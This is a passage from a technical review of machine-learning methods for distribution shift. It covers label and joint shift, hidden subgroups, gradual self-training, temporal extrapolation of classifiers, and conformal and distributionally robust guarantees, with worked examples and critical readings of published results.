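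Tasche pointed this out for categorical labels in 2022, and his *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) extends the analysis to labels of any kind, including numbers. The ambiguity in the two-class example disappears if b(y) must also equal Q(y)/P(y), the actual change in the frequency of class y. Because the source classes are equally common, β must then equal the target odds of infection. This holds for β = 1/4, since 0.20/0.80 = 1/4. It fails for β = 4, which requires a prevalence of 0.80 but gives 0.72. With two classes, the constraint is the same as the invariant density ratio, and SLD finds the solution. An estimate of the target prevalence from another source, such as a survey, would also determine β. But the unlabelled data give no reason to prefer this constraint to its alternatives. If the change of test had been a pure covariate shift, the same results would have meant that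 45% of people were infected.

Even under label shift, unlabelled data may not identify the new label distribution if the inputs are too coarse for the labels. Tasche gives an example in which the label can be any real number but the input takes only two values. He ran a generalised form of SLD from three initial guesses. Each run fitted the target input distribution to within about 0.0001, but the three estimated label distributions clearly differed. He suggests the source distribution as the obvious default initial guess, though the other two guesses led to equally good fits.

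### A shift in the label and a few features

A different way to allow for changes in both inputs and labels is to limit how many features take part. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call this sparse joint shift. Let I be a set of at most m features, and write $x_I$ for their values and $x_{rest}$ for those of the others. The assumption is

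$$Q(x_{rest} \mid x_I, y) = P(x_{rest} \mid x_I, y)$$

For example, a company may want to predict which customers will leave. Over two years, departures become more common in some states and rarer in others, but within each state, the customers who leave have the same other characteristics as before, and so do those who stay. This is a label shift within each state but not across all customers, because the mix of states among departing customers has changed. Someone who knew that the state was the relevant feature could correct the count for each state separately.

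Usually nobody knows which features have shifted, and a different set J might explain the same target inputs. Let w(x,y) be the ratio Q(x,y)/P(x,y) under the true explanation and w′(x,y) the ratio under the rival one. Both reproduce the target inputs, so for every x

$$\sum_y \bigl[w(x,y) - w'(x,y)\bigr]\,P(x,y) = 0$$

The bracket depends only on the label and the features in I and J, so for each label it stays constant when those features are fixed and the others vary. If the source distributions of the other features are linearly independent across labels, so that no weighted sum of them cancels out, the bracket must be zero for every label and the explanations coincide. This requires some features outside both sets, so the shift cannot be identifiable in general if more than half of the features may take part in it.

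The SEES estimator searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. It then applies these weights to the classifier's errors on the source to estimate its accuracy on the target. For discrete features, SEES fits a linear regression for each candidate set of features and keeps the set that fits best. For continuous features, it solves a single convex optimisation problem with a penalty that favours few features.

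Chen and colleagues tested SEES on COVID-19 records. In the source data, 40% of both older and younger people tested positive. In the target data, they raised the rate to 80% for older people and 50% for younger ones. A classifier's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points, and SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points without target labels. BBSE, a label shift method, estimated 26.3, and KLIEP, a covariate shift method, estimated 1.6. SEES also correctly identified age as the feature that had shifted along with the label.

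They constructed that shift to satisfy the assumption. The comparison on shifts that occurred by themselves, between states or between years, is more informative. These are the typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) in the estimated change of accuracy:

| Data | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
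| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an error reduction of up to 66%, comes from comparing 1.7 with 5.0 in the last row. The reduction relative to BBSE in that row is 19%, and the discrete version does slightly worse than BBSE. The gains on the other datasets are more convincing. In the simulations, the error often grew as more features shifted, and SEES was slightly less accurate than BBSE under a pure label shift. Methods with weaker assumptions usually lose some accuracy in this way because they have to estimate more from the same data.

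### Hidden groups

Sometimes the variable that changed is one that nobody recorded in the target. In the "soda" and "pop" example, that variable is the speaker's region. In a slightly messier version of the example, 90% of people in region A say "soda", but only 20% in region B do. 90% of the source pictures come from A, compared with 30% of the target pictures. A program guesses each picture's region from its background, and it guesses "A" for 80% of pictures from A and 30% of those from B. The picture gives no other information about the region or the word.

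In the target, the share of people who say "soda" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The program guesses "A" for 45% of the target pictures. An analyst who has the source words and regions, but only pictures from the target, will get very different answers depending on the assumption:

| Assumption | Estimated share of "soda" |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the posterior given the picture is unchanged | 0.78 |
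| Label shift: pictures are unchanged given the word | −0.51 |
| Only the frequencies of the regions changed | 0.41 |

The label shift estimate is impossible, which at least serves as a warning. The covariate shift estimate is equally useless but looks reasonable. (If everyone in a region used the same word, the region would determine the label, and the label shift correction would be right.)

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, give the general solution. Let U be the group. Its frequencies change, but everything else keeps its distribution within each group. By Bayes' theorem,

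$$Q(Y \mid X) \propto \sum_u P(Y \mid X, u)\,P(u \mid X)\,\frac{Q(u)}{P(u)}$$

Labelled source data that include the group provide everything here except Q(u). Adjusted classify and count can estimate Q(u), with the group in place of the label. In the example, (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30 of the target pictures come from A. The posterior for "soda", given a picture that the program assigns to A, then falls from 0.87 to 0.57. The correction depends on differences in background between the two regions' pictures. If pictures from both regions looked the same, the program would assign them to A equally often, the denominator would be zero, and the target pictures would contain no information about the change.

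The problem is harder when nobody recorded the group in the source either. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then require two additional variables in the source, but not in the target. In their medical example, X is the raw health record, Y is the disease and the group U is the patient's income. A proxy W, such as the area where the patient lives, is a noisy indication of U and is related to the other variables only through U. A concept C, such as a physician's summary of the infection, accounts for the entire relation between X and Y within each group.

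Among patients with the same summary c, X and W are independent within each income group, so the table of X against W is a sum of product tables, one per group. Counting only the patients who have the disease multiplies each group's part of the table by P(disease | c, u), which differs between groups. An eigenvalue decomposition that compares the two tables can therefore separate the groups and recover the distribution of W in each. The remaining probabilities follow from linear equations. The decomposition doesn't show which income group is which, but this doesn't matter because the formula sums over them.

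The argument requires X and W to have at least as many distinct values as there are groups. Every group in the target must also occur in the source, and the groups must differ in how often patients with the same summary have the disease. If poorer patients start to receive a new treatment, the relations within that group change and the correction is wrong. The exact algorithm is impractical for continuous data, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead fit a statistical model with a hidden variable. They report that it outperforms corrections for covariate shift and label shift.

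### A posterior that changes without crossing one half

All of these methods use a change in the inputs to work out a change in the labels. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study a case where the inputs need not change and the old classifier requires no correction. Let $\eta_P(x)$ and $\eta_Q(x)$ be the probabilities of the positive class given x in source and target. They assume that

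$$\bigl(\eta_P(x) - \tfrac12\bigr)\bigl(\eta_Q(x) - \tfrac12\bigr) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl|\eta_P(x) - \tfrac12\bigr| \ge C\,\bigl|\eta_Q(x) - \tfrac12\bigr|^{\gamma}$$

The condition on the left requires each input's more probable class to be the same in the source and the target. One of the paper's examples is crowdsourcing, where members of the public provide the source labels and experts provide the target labels. The public makes more mistakes, but as long as most people get each question right, their majority answer matches the experts'. The condition on the right prevents the source labels from being close to a coin toss on questions where the experts' answers are clear. The smaller γ is, the more informative the source labels are.

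The best possible classifier picks the more probable class, so the same classifier is best in both source and target. Choosing the less probable class at x adds an extra error of $2|\eta(x) - \tfrac12|$. Suppose a learner is consistent in the source, meaning that its error there approaches the lowest achievable error as its training sample grows. Any mistakes that remain must then be rare or lie where $\eta_P$ is close to one half. At such inputs $\eta_Q$ is also close to one half, so the mistakes add little error in the target, and the extra error there also shrinks to zero, though perhaps slowly. With C = 1, γ = 2 and identical input distributions, the extra target error is at most $\sqrt{2E}$, where E is the extra source error. Lowering this bound from 10% to 1% requires E to fall from 0.5% to 0.005%. Cai and Wei's convergence rate, which covers learners that also have some target labels,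 still goes to zero as the source sample grows when there are no target labels.

A consistent classifier is the best available, but it need not be accurate. Suppose that half of the inputs have a posterior of 0.9 in the source and the other half 0.1, and that in the target the 0.9 falls to 0.6. The old classifier is still optimal, but its error rate rises from 10% to 25%. The prevalence falls from 0.50 to 0.35, while classify and count still returns 0.50, with or without the adjustment. So when the boundary does not move, decisions made at a threshold of one half remain optimal, but the classifier's probabilities and prevalence estimates can be wrong. Decisions made at other thresholds can also be wrong. If a clinic treats everyone whose risk is above 20%, a patient whose risk falls from 30% to 10% should no longer be treated, even though the more probable class is the same.

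### Which assumption to make

Each correction is right under its own assumption and may be badly wrong under another. Kouw and Loog (2019) make the same point about adaptive classifiers in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*. Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. With the cheaper laboratory test, one classifier gave 0.02 and another 0.58, and this disagreement showed that the label shift assumption was false. But agreement between classifiers does not confirm that assumption.

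The star ratings are the clearest example. In the balanced sample of reviews, 60% are positive when the bar is three stars. A classifier with a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.2 under that definition labels 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the reviews positive. When the shop raises the bar to four stars, the texts stay the same, so the classifier still labels 62% of them positive. Adjusted classify and count returns (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60, but the true prevalence is now 0.40. It returns 0.60 with any other classifier too, because its inputs are the same as before the change. SLD starts at 0.60 and stops there because the average posterior is also 0.60.

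A more elaborate method cannot avoid this. Label shift, the constrained form of factorizable joint shift, sparse joint shift and the hidden-group model all include "nothing has changed" as a special case, which fits perfectly if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. Where one of these assumptions makes the target identifiable, no other solution fits, so a correct algorithm must return "nothing has changed".

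A change in the inputs can make the error harder to notice. Suppose that negative reviews become more common, so that one-star and two-star reviews make up 30% each and the other ratings 13.3% each, and that the shop also raises the threshold for a positive review to four stars. Under the old definition, the change in inputs is a perfect label shift. Every classifier leads to the same adjusted count of 0.40, SLD gives the same estimate, and the source classes, mixed in those proportions, reproduce the distribution of the target texts exactly. The estimate is still wrong, because the true prevalence under the new definition is 0.27.

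## Following or extrapolating a gradual change

The corrections for label shift and related assumptions compare data from before a change with data from after it. When the change is gradual, data collected during it can resolve uncertainties that remain after that comparison.

### Two clusters that trade places

*Learning Future Classifiers without Additional Data* (Kumagai and Iwata, 2016) uses an artificial dataset of points in a plane. The points form two round clusters of the same size and shape, one for each class. The cluster centres lie 4 units from a midpoint, on opposite sides, and the clusters rotate about it, keeping their labels. After half a turn, each cluster is where the other one started. Comparing P(X) at the start and end therefore shows no change, but the old classifier is now wrong about almost every point.

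Suppose an observer also gets an unlabelled snapshot after every 9 degrees of rotation. Each centre is 0.63 units from its own previous position and almost 8 units from the other cluster's. The observer can carry the labels all the way round by matching each cluster to the nearest one in the previous snapshot. This fails if the snapshots are 90 degrees apart, because each new centre is 5.7 units from both old ones.

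The proof that two worlds with the same inputs are indistinguishable still applies, since it covers a sequence of unlabelled samples as well as a single one. The classes could have swapped labels between any two snapshots without any point moving. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that the members of each class move only a little between snapshots. The same assumption gives the wrong answer if the observer sees only the start and the end, because it implies that nothing has changed.

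### Gradual self-training

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse an algorithm that follows a gradual change. It starts with a classifier trained on labelled source data and then receives unlabelled samples from successive periods, the last of which is the target. In each period, the current classifier labels the new sample, and the algorithm uses these pseudo-labels to train a new classifier, which labels the next period's sample.

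Retraining on pseudo-labels moves the boundary because of regularisation, a limit on the size of the model's weights, which makes training favour a boundary with plenty of room on both sides. After the clusters have rotated by 9 degrees, the old line still separates them, but a line rotated by 9 degrees leaves more room. Without regularisation, training could return the old classifier, because it already agrees perfectly with its own pseudo-labels.

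The guarantee for linear classifiers needs three main assumptions. In every period, some linear classifier must separate most of the data with a margin γ, the distance between the boundary and the nearest inputs. Between periods, the inputs of each class may move by at most ρ, which must be smaller than γ. The class frequencies must stay the same.

Kumar and colleagues measure error with the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input, 0 for a correctly classified input at least γ from the boundary, and in between for correct inputs that are closer. Let L be the old classifier's loss in the previous period, L′ the new classifier's loss in the current one, and α* the lowest loss that any allowed classifier achieves in the current period. With unlimited unlabelled data,

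$$L' \le \frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}\,L + \alpha^*$$

The old classifier can mislabel an input after the move only if it already mislabelled that input or the input lay within ρ of the boundary. Such inputs had a loss of at least 1 − ρ/γ, so their share, ε, is at most L/(1 − ρ/γ). The best classifier for the current period has a loss of at most α* + ε on the pseudo-labels, and the new classifier does at least as well on them. Measuring the loss on the correct labels instead adds at most another ε, which bounds the new classifier's loss by α* + 2ε plus a sampling term. With n unlabelled inputs per period, the sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

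Over T periods the factors multiply, and the bound becomes

$$L_T \le \left(\frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}\right)^{T+1}\left(\alpha_0 + \text{sampling term}\right)$$

where α₀ is the initial loss. If each step is half the margin, the factor is 4. An initial loss of 0.1% then gives a bound of 26% after three periods and more than 100% after four, even with unlimited data. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss really does grow exponentially, so a better proof could not remove this growth without further assumptions. If the classes are perfectly separable and data are unlimited, however, the loss stays at zero however far the classes travel.

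Self-training can also do harm when the distribution stays the same. One round can double a classifier's loss, which would not change if the classifier were left alone.

For round clusters like those in the rotating example, Kumar and colleagues prove a stronger result. The classifier is optimal again after every step if it starts close to optimal, each step moves each centre by at most a quarter of its distance from the midpoint, and unlabelled data are unlimited. In the example, steps can be up to 14 degrees, so 13 equal steps are enough for half a turn. The proof concerns an idealised version of self-training that looks for each new classifier only near the previous one.

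### Experiments along the path

Kumar and colleagues compared gradual self-training with a source classifier that never adapts, with self-training directly on the target, and with self-training on all the unlabelled data pooled together. They used artificial clusters in 100 dimensions, handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and photographs of American high-school students labelled by gender. The labelled photographs date from 1905 to 1935, and the target photographs from 1969 to 1973. These are the accuracies on the target:

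| Method | Clusters | Rotated digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on pooled data | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

For the clusters and the digits, self-training on the target used as many unlabelled examples as gradual self-training, so the gain from the gradual method did not come from a larger sample. Regularisation mattered as much as expected from the theory. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered accuracy on the digits from 83.8% to 45.8%.

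Gradual self-training also needs the inputs themselves to change gradually, not only the mixture of inputs. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues slowly replaced nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, with no digits at intermediate angles. Although the mixture changed in small steps, gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for direct adaptation.

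These results may seem stronger evidence about changes in the labelling function than they are, because the difficulty with the photographs and digits is mainly that new kinds of input appear. The correct label of a photograph does not depend on the year the classifier sees it, and rotating one digit does not change the label of another. The labelling function does change for the rotating clusters, where the same point belongs to one class at the start and to the other after half a turn.

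### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound in which the errors add up instead of multiplying. Let Δ be the average distance between the joint distributions of successive periods, roughly how far a typical item has to move, including any change in its label. For suitable neural networks, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the target error is at most

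$$\varepsilon_0 + T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}$$

where ε₀ is the source error. TΔ is the length of the path from source to target, so a detour costs more than a direct route. The term T/√n is the error from fitting a finite sample in every period. It grows with the number of periods while the last term shrinks, so for a path of fixed length there is a best number of periods. In experiments on four datasets, including rotated digits and the school photographs, the target error first fell and then rose as Wang and colleagues added periods.

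The bound does not explain why adapting along the path is better than keeping the source classifier unchanged. Its proof uses a lemma that limits how much the error of any fixed classifier can differ between two distributions. Applied along the whole path, the lemma also bounds the error of the unadapted source classifier by ε₀ plus a multiple of TΔ. The margin argument of Kumar and colleagues does distinguish the two, because it can guarantee zero loss for the adapted classifier over a path on which the source classifier ends up misclassifying every example.

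### Predicting the next classifier

Self-training needs inputs from every period up to the target. Kumagai and Iwata's method instead uses labelled data from a series of past periods to build classifiers for future periods from which no data are available. Such classifiers could be used in antivirus software on offline computers, which cannot receive updates.

Each period t has its own logistic regression, a linear classifier with a vector of weights $w_t$. A time-series model then predicts each weight from its own values in the previous m periods:

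$$w_t = A_0 + A_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + A_m w_{t-m} + \text{noise}$$

The coefficients $A_k$ describe the trend. One version of the method fits the classifiers and then the trend. Another fits both together, which works better when each period has few labels.

The rotating clusters suit this model very well. If the clusters turn by an angle φ per period, the ideal weights follow a sine and a cosine, for which

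$$w_t = 2\cos(\varphi)\,w_{t-1} - w_{t-2}$$

Two past periods are therefore enough to predict the next one exactly. At 90 degrees per period the formula becomes $w_t = -w_{t-2}$, so extrapolation still works, even though an observer with only unlabelled snapshots would lose track of the clusters.

Kumagai and Iwata tested the method on two versions of the rotating clusters, on a set of electricity records called ELEC2, and on games from Chess.com. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive item a higher score than a random negative one, averaged over ten future periods. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the version that fits everything together:

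| Data | Latest period only | All past periods pooled | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, 9 degrees per period | 0.930 | 0.512 | 0.967 |
| Clusters, 90 degrees per period | 0.459 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| ELEC2 | 0.898 | 0.915 | 0.925 |
| Chess.com | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.852 |

The gains on real data are small, and much of the improvement over training on only the latest period seems to come from using more data. On ELEC2, pooling alone accounts for 0.017 of the 0.027 gain. On Chess.com, extrapolation beats pooling by 0.002, far less than the standard error of about 0.02. The methods performed similarly there from the fifth future period onwards. Kumagai and Iwata, in *Learning Non-Linear Dynamics of Decision Boundaries for Maintaining Classification Performance*, later extended the approach to boundaries that change nonlinearly.

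*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) replaces the linear trend with a recurrent network, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. At each step, its method, DRAIN, generates all the weights of a classifier, evaluates them on that period's labelled data, and feeds them into the next step. After the last labelled period, it runs for one more step to generate the weights of the classifier for the future.

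Bai and colleagues tested DRAIN on the single period after the training data. Their datasets include two interlocking crescents, or "moons", that turn by 18 degrees per period, and articles from the news site Mashable whose popularity the classifier has to predict. The table gives error rates, so lower is better:

| Data | Latest period only | All past periods pooled | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons | 14.9% | 22.4% | 3.2% |
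| Rotating digits | 17.2% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| Space shuttle records | 0.91% | 0.77% | 0.26% |
| ELEC2 | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| News popularity | 36.0% | 33.8% | 38.3% |

DRAIN's result on ELEC2 is impressive because it halves the error on data whose trend nobody designed. On the rotating digits, a simpler method achieves part of the gain, since fine-tuning one classifier on each period in turn reduces the error to 10.1%. On the news data, DRAIN is worse than every alternative tested. Bai and colleagues attribute this to weak drift in that dataset, which seems plausible, but it means that users need to know whether there is a trend before trying to extrapolate it. The paper also includes a theorem that, under its assumptions, DRAIN has a lower error than fine-tuning, which in turn has a lower error than pooling, but the measured order on the news data is the reverse.

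### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this problem temporal domain generalisation. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes a discrete version, where the task is to predict a model for the next period, from a continuous one, where observations may be irregularly spaced and the model must work at any future time.

The most sceptical results come from Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*. They tested models with 70 million to 770 million parameters on language modelling, news summaries, news tags, categories of academic papers, satellite images and school photographs. One of their methods continues the last change in the parameters θ:

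$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

The other methods include averaging past models and shrinking the parameters of the latest one. No method consistently beat the latest model across the tasks, and extrapolation did worse than it. To check whether a poor choice of α was the cause, Madaan and colleagues tuned it for news summaries using future data, which a real user would not have. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means a step backwards.

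Extrapolation is difficult partly because very different parameters can produce the same classifier. If each period's network is trained from scratch, the difference between two periods' parameters may have little to do with how the data changed. Initializing each network with the previous one's parameters helped considerably, but not enough to make extrapolation reliable.

Madaan and colleagues did not test methods like DRAIN on these models, because predicting every parameter of a large network is too expensive. More recent methods try to reduce that cost. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, train a model for each past period and average their weights, giving more influence to models that they project to be closer to the future. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*,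 keep a pretrained model's weights $W_{pre}$ fixed and add a small correction that changes with time:

$$W_t = W_{pre} + B\,F_t\,A$$

LoTiC keeps the matrices B and A the same in every period and changes only the small square matrix $F_t$, so it has far fewer numbers to extrapolate. By default, $F_t = \exp(tM)$ for a learned matrix M. This form can represent steady growth, decay and rotation.

LoTiC came first in 14 of 15 settings, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. On the rotating moons, its accuracy in future periods was above 97% after 15 observed periods, though a steady rotation is the kind of trend the method can represent. More interestingly, it led in nine of ten settings with real data, some of which used the same collections of photographs, news and academic papers as Madaan and colleagues. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because LoTiC learns from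 the labelled data of all past periods together, whereas Madaan and colleagues gave their methods only the saved parameters of past models. The real datasets also mix changes in topics and class frequencies with any change in the labelling function, so a better score does not show that a method predicted a new labelling rule.

### A boundary that moves while the inputs stay still

Suppose the two rotating clusters are replaced with a single disc of evenly spread points, and a line through its centre divides the classes. The line turns by 9 degrees per period. The classes remain equally common, and the points of each class need to move only a little to match the next period's distribution, so two of the three assumptions behind gradual self-training hold. The third, a margin between the classes, fails because there are always points right next to the line.

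Every unlabelled snapshot of the disc now has the same distribution, whichever way the line turns and even if it doesn't turn. Self-training therefore returns the old line, apart from sampling noise, however slowly the true line turns. The old line misclassifies 5% of the points after one period, half after ten and all after twenty.

Clusters can also temporarily lose the margin between them. If two identical clusters approach each other, merge and separate again, the unlabelled snapshots can be the same whether the clusters passed through each other or turned back. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the class centres to stay well apart.

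Extrapolation can still work on the disc because the change doesn't have to be visible in the inputs. Labels from past periods show how fast the line has been turning, and the formula for the rotating clusters then gives the line's next position. This works only if the line keeps turning at the same rate.

### A revision that breaks the trend

In a hypothetical examination, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the pass mark has risen by 0.1 points a year for ten years to 4.0. If the trend continues for another five years, the pass mark will be 4.5. A classifier that still uses 4.0 will then misclassify 5% of candidates, and one that extrapolates the trend will misclassify none. If the examiners instead reset the mark to 3.0 next year and leave it there, then after five years the old classifier will misclassify 10% of candidates and the extrapolating one 15%.

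The labels from the past ten years are the same in both cases, so no way of fitting the trend can predict which future will follow. Cai and colleagues state that their method assumes coherent evolution, not arbitrary changes between periods. The clusters that turn by 90 degrees per period meet this condition despite their large steps, because every step is the same.

Gradual self-training also fails after an abrupt revision of the labelling function. Suppose somebody swaps the names of the two classes overnight while the clusters continue to rotate slowly. The classifier is then wrong about nearly every point, and further self-training does not correct it, because each new classifier learns from the labels predicted by the previous one. The later classifiers will follow the clusters accurately but give them the wrong names until someone supplies new labels.

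## Guarantees against a bounded change

Even if the new labelling function is unknown, there may be grounds to say that it differs from the old one on at most 5% of inputs. Guarantees based on such a limit bound the error, provided that the change is no larger than a chosen size, called the radius. They differ mainly in how they measure the change.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between the source distribution P and the target distribution Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event:

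$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

An event here is any set of input-label pairs. "The classifier is wrong" is such an event, so the error of a fixed classifier can rise by at most $d_{TV}$. "The label is positive" is another, so the prevalence can rise or fall by at most $d_{TV}$.

Suppose P(X) stays the same and the new rule relabels inputs with a total probability of r. The event of drawing one of these inputs with its old label then has probability r in the source and 0 in the target. No event's probability differs by more, so the distance is r. When the shop raises the threshold for a positive review from three stars to four, r is 0.2 in the balanced sample. An analyst who knew only this figure and the old prevalence of 0.6 could say that the new prevalence lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The true value is 0.4, the lower end of that range.

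### Prediction sets that allow for a shift

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels, built to contain the true one with a stated probability, called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version, which uses labelled items held out of training. Each item gets a score that is high when the label looks wrong for the input, such as one minus the model's probability for that label. With 99 such items and a desired coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

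If the new item comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces larger sets.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a shift lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance, because that distance bounds the change in the probability of any event, including the event that the set contains the true label. Calibrating at 95% therefore keeps coverage at 90% or above when r is 0.05. Once r reaches 0.10, the required level is 100%, so the set for every input must include every label, which makes the sets useless.

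Part of the problem is that r limits how many inputs change label but doesn't identify them. Assume again that the text of a review reveals its rating. Somebody who knows that only three-star reviews can change class can give those reviews both labels and all others one. These sets always contain the true label, and their average size is 1.2. Somebody who knows only that r is at most 0.2, and who chooses without randomizing which inputs get a single label, can choose at most a tenth of the inputs if coverage is to stay at 90%, because the new rule might relabel all the chosen ones. The average size is then at least 1.9.

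Coverage within a single class is even harder to protect. If 5% of all inputs move into a class that then makes up 10% of the target, those inputs are half of the class, and the prediction sets may miss the true label for all of them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies class-conditional coverage when nothing limits the shift. Its proof keeps fixed everything a learner can observe without labels, changes the scores of the true labels, and so derives a minimum number of target labels.

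Barber and colleagues also allow the calibration items to come from different distributions, as records collected over several years may do. The user gives item i a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, usually larger for recent items, and the loss of coverage is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the full sequence of data and the same sequence with item i and the new item swapped. For independent items, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two items. On the ELEC2 electricity records, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction dropped far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The weights help only if recent labelled items exist, however.

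Total variation is also stricter than necessary, because it covers every event, while coverage depends only on whether a score lies below a threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores. In one of its examples, the older bound allows a coverage loss of 2, which guarantees nothing, while the new one supports intervals with 90% coverage in large samples. But the scores depend on the true labels, so unlabelled target data are not enough to measure this distance either.

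### When the old label was certain

Another way to limit a change is through the likelihood ratio. Suppose that no input-label pair is more than G times as probable in the target as in the source. The error rate is the total probability of the pairs that the classifier gets wrong, and each of these can grow by a factor of at most G, so

$$R_T(h) \le G\,R_S(h)$$

If G is 2, a classifier with a source error of 2% has a target error of at most 4%. Pagnoni and colleagues proved the same inequality for covariate shift, using a ratio of input frequencies. The ratio here compares the frequencies of input-label pairs, so the bound also covers changes in the labelling function.

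It does not cover all of them. In the star example, the pair of a three-star text and the label "negative" has probability 0 under the old definition and a positive probability under the new one, so no finite G is large enough. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) over the target distribution, is infinite for the same reason. The table compares the three measures at a single input whose probability of being positive changes:

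| Probability of "positive" | Total variation | KL divergence | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 |
| from 1% to 99% | 0.98 | 4.5 | 99 |
| from 0% to 100% | 1 | infinite | infinite |

A limit on the likelihood ratio or the KL divergence therefore suits gradual changes in uncertain outcomes, such as a group of borrowers whose default rate doubles from 5% to 10%. It rules out by assumption any flips in labels that were certain, which a revised definition often causes. A limit on total variation can allow such flips because the distance stays finite. Over the whole distribution, the distance is just the proportion of inputs whose labels flip. If the limit applies separately at each input, however, a flipped label has a total variation distance of 1 at that input, so a radius of 0.2 would exclude the change of cut point even though it affects only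 20% of reviews.

### Training against the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation uses the radius during training. Instead of minimising the average loss L in the source, the learner minimises the largest average loss over a set B of distributions within the radius:

$$\min_h\; \max_{Q \in B}\; E_Q[L(h(X),Y)]$$

For ordinary classification in which all errors count equally, the classifier with the lowest source error can already be a robust choice. This is true if the limit applies to the joint distribution, because the worst-case error then depends on the classifier only through its source error and never falls as the source error rises. With a total variation radius of r, for example, the worst-case error is the source error plus r, up to a maximum of 1. The classifier with the lowest source error is also robust if the limit applies to P(Y|X) at each input and the classifier can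 choose any label for each input.

Robust training makes a difference when some errors are worse than others or when the model predicts a number. Suppose a clinic considers missing an ill patient four times as bad as treating a healthy one. It then treats everyone whose risk exceeds 20%. If each patient's probabilities of being ill and of being healthy may change by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, minimising the worst-case loss lowers the threshold to about 12%.

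In *Learning from a Biased Sample*, Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) limit only the change in P(Y|X). The ratio Q(y|x)/P(y|x) must lie between 1/Γ and Γ for every input and outcome, while P(X) may change almost freely. They have biased samples in mind, such as a health survey in which people's willingness to respond depends on their health as well as their recorded characteristics.

In the worst distribution that this limit allows, the largest losses at each input count Γ times and the others 1/Γ times. For the probabilities to sum to one, the larger weight must apply to a share of 1/(Γ+1). With Γ = 2, the worst third counts double and the rest counts half. Sahoo and colleagues implement this by minimising the source average of

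$$\frac{L}{\Gamma} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)a(x) + \left(\Gamma - \frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)\max(L - a(x),\,0)$$

where a(x) is the loss above which the larger weight applies. One neural network learns the predictions and another learns a(x). A sufficiently flexible model does not even need target inputs for this, because the best robust prediction at each input is the same however common that input becomes. A restricted model, such as a linear one, has to reweight the source data to match the target inputs.

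They also show what can go wrong when the limit applies to the joint distribution instead. In their example, the outcome is 4 or −4 for one kind of input and 10 or −10 for the other. The positive value has probability two thirds in both cases, so the best ordinary predictions are the averages, 1.33 and 3.33. With Γ = 1.5, the negative outcomes could be as common as the positive ones, so the conditional method predicts 0 for both kinds. The joint method leaves the first prediction at 1.33 and lowers the second to 1.00, which reverses their order. It protects only the second kind of input, where errors are larger.

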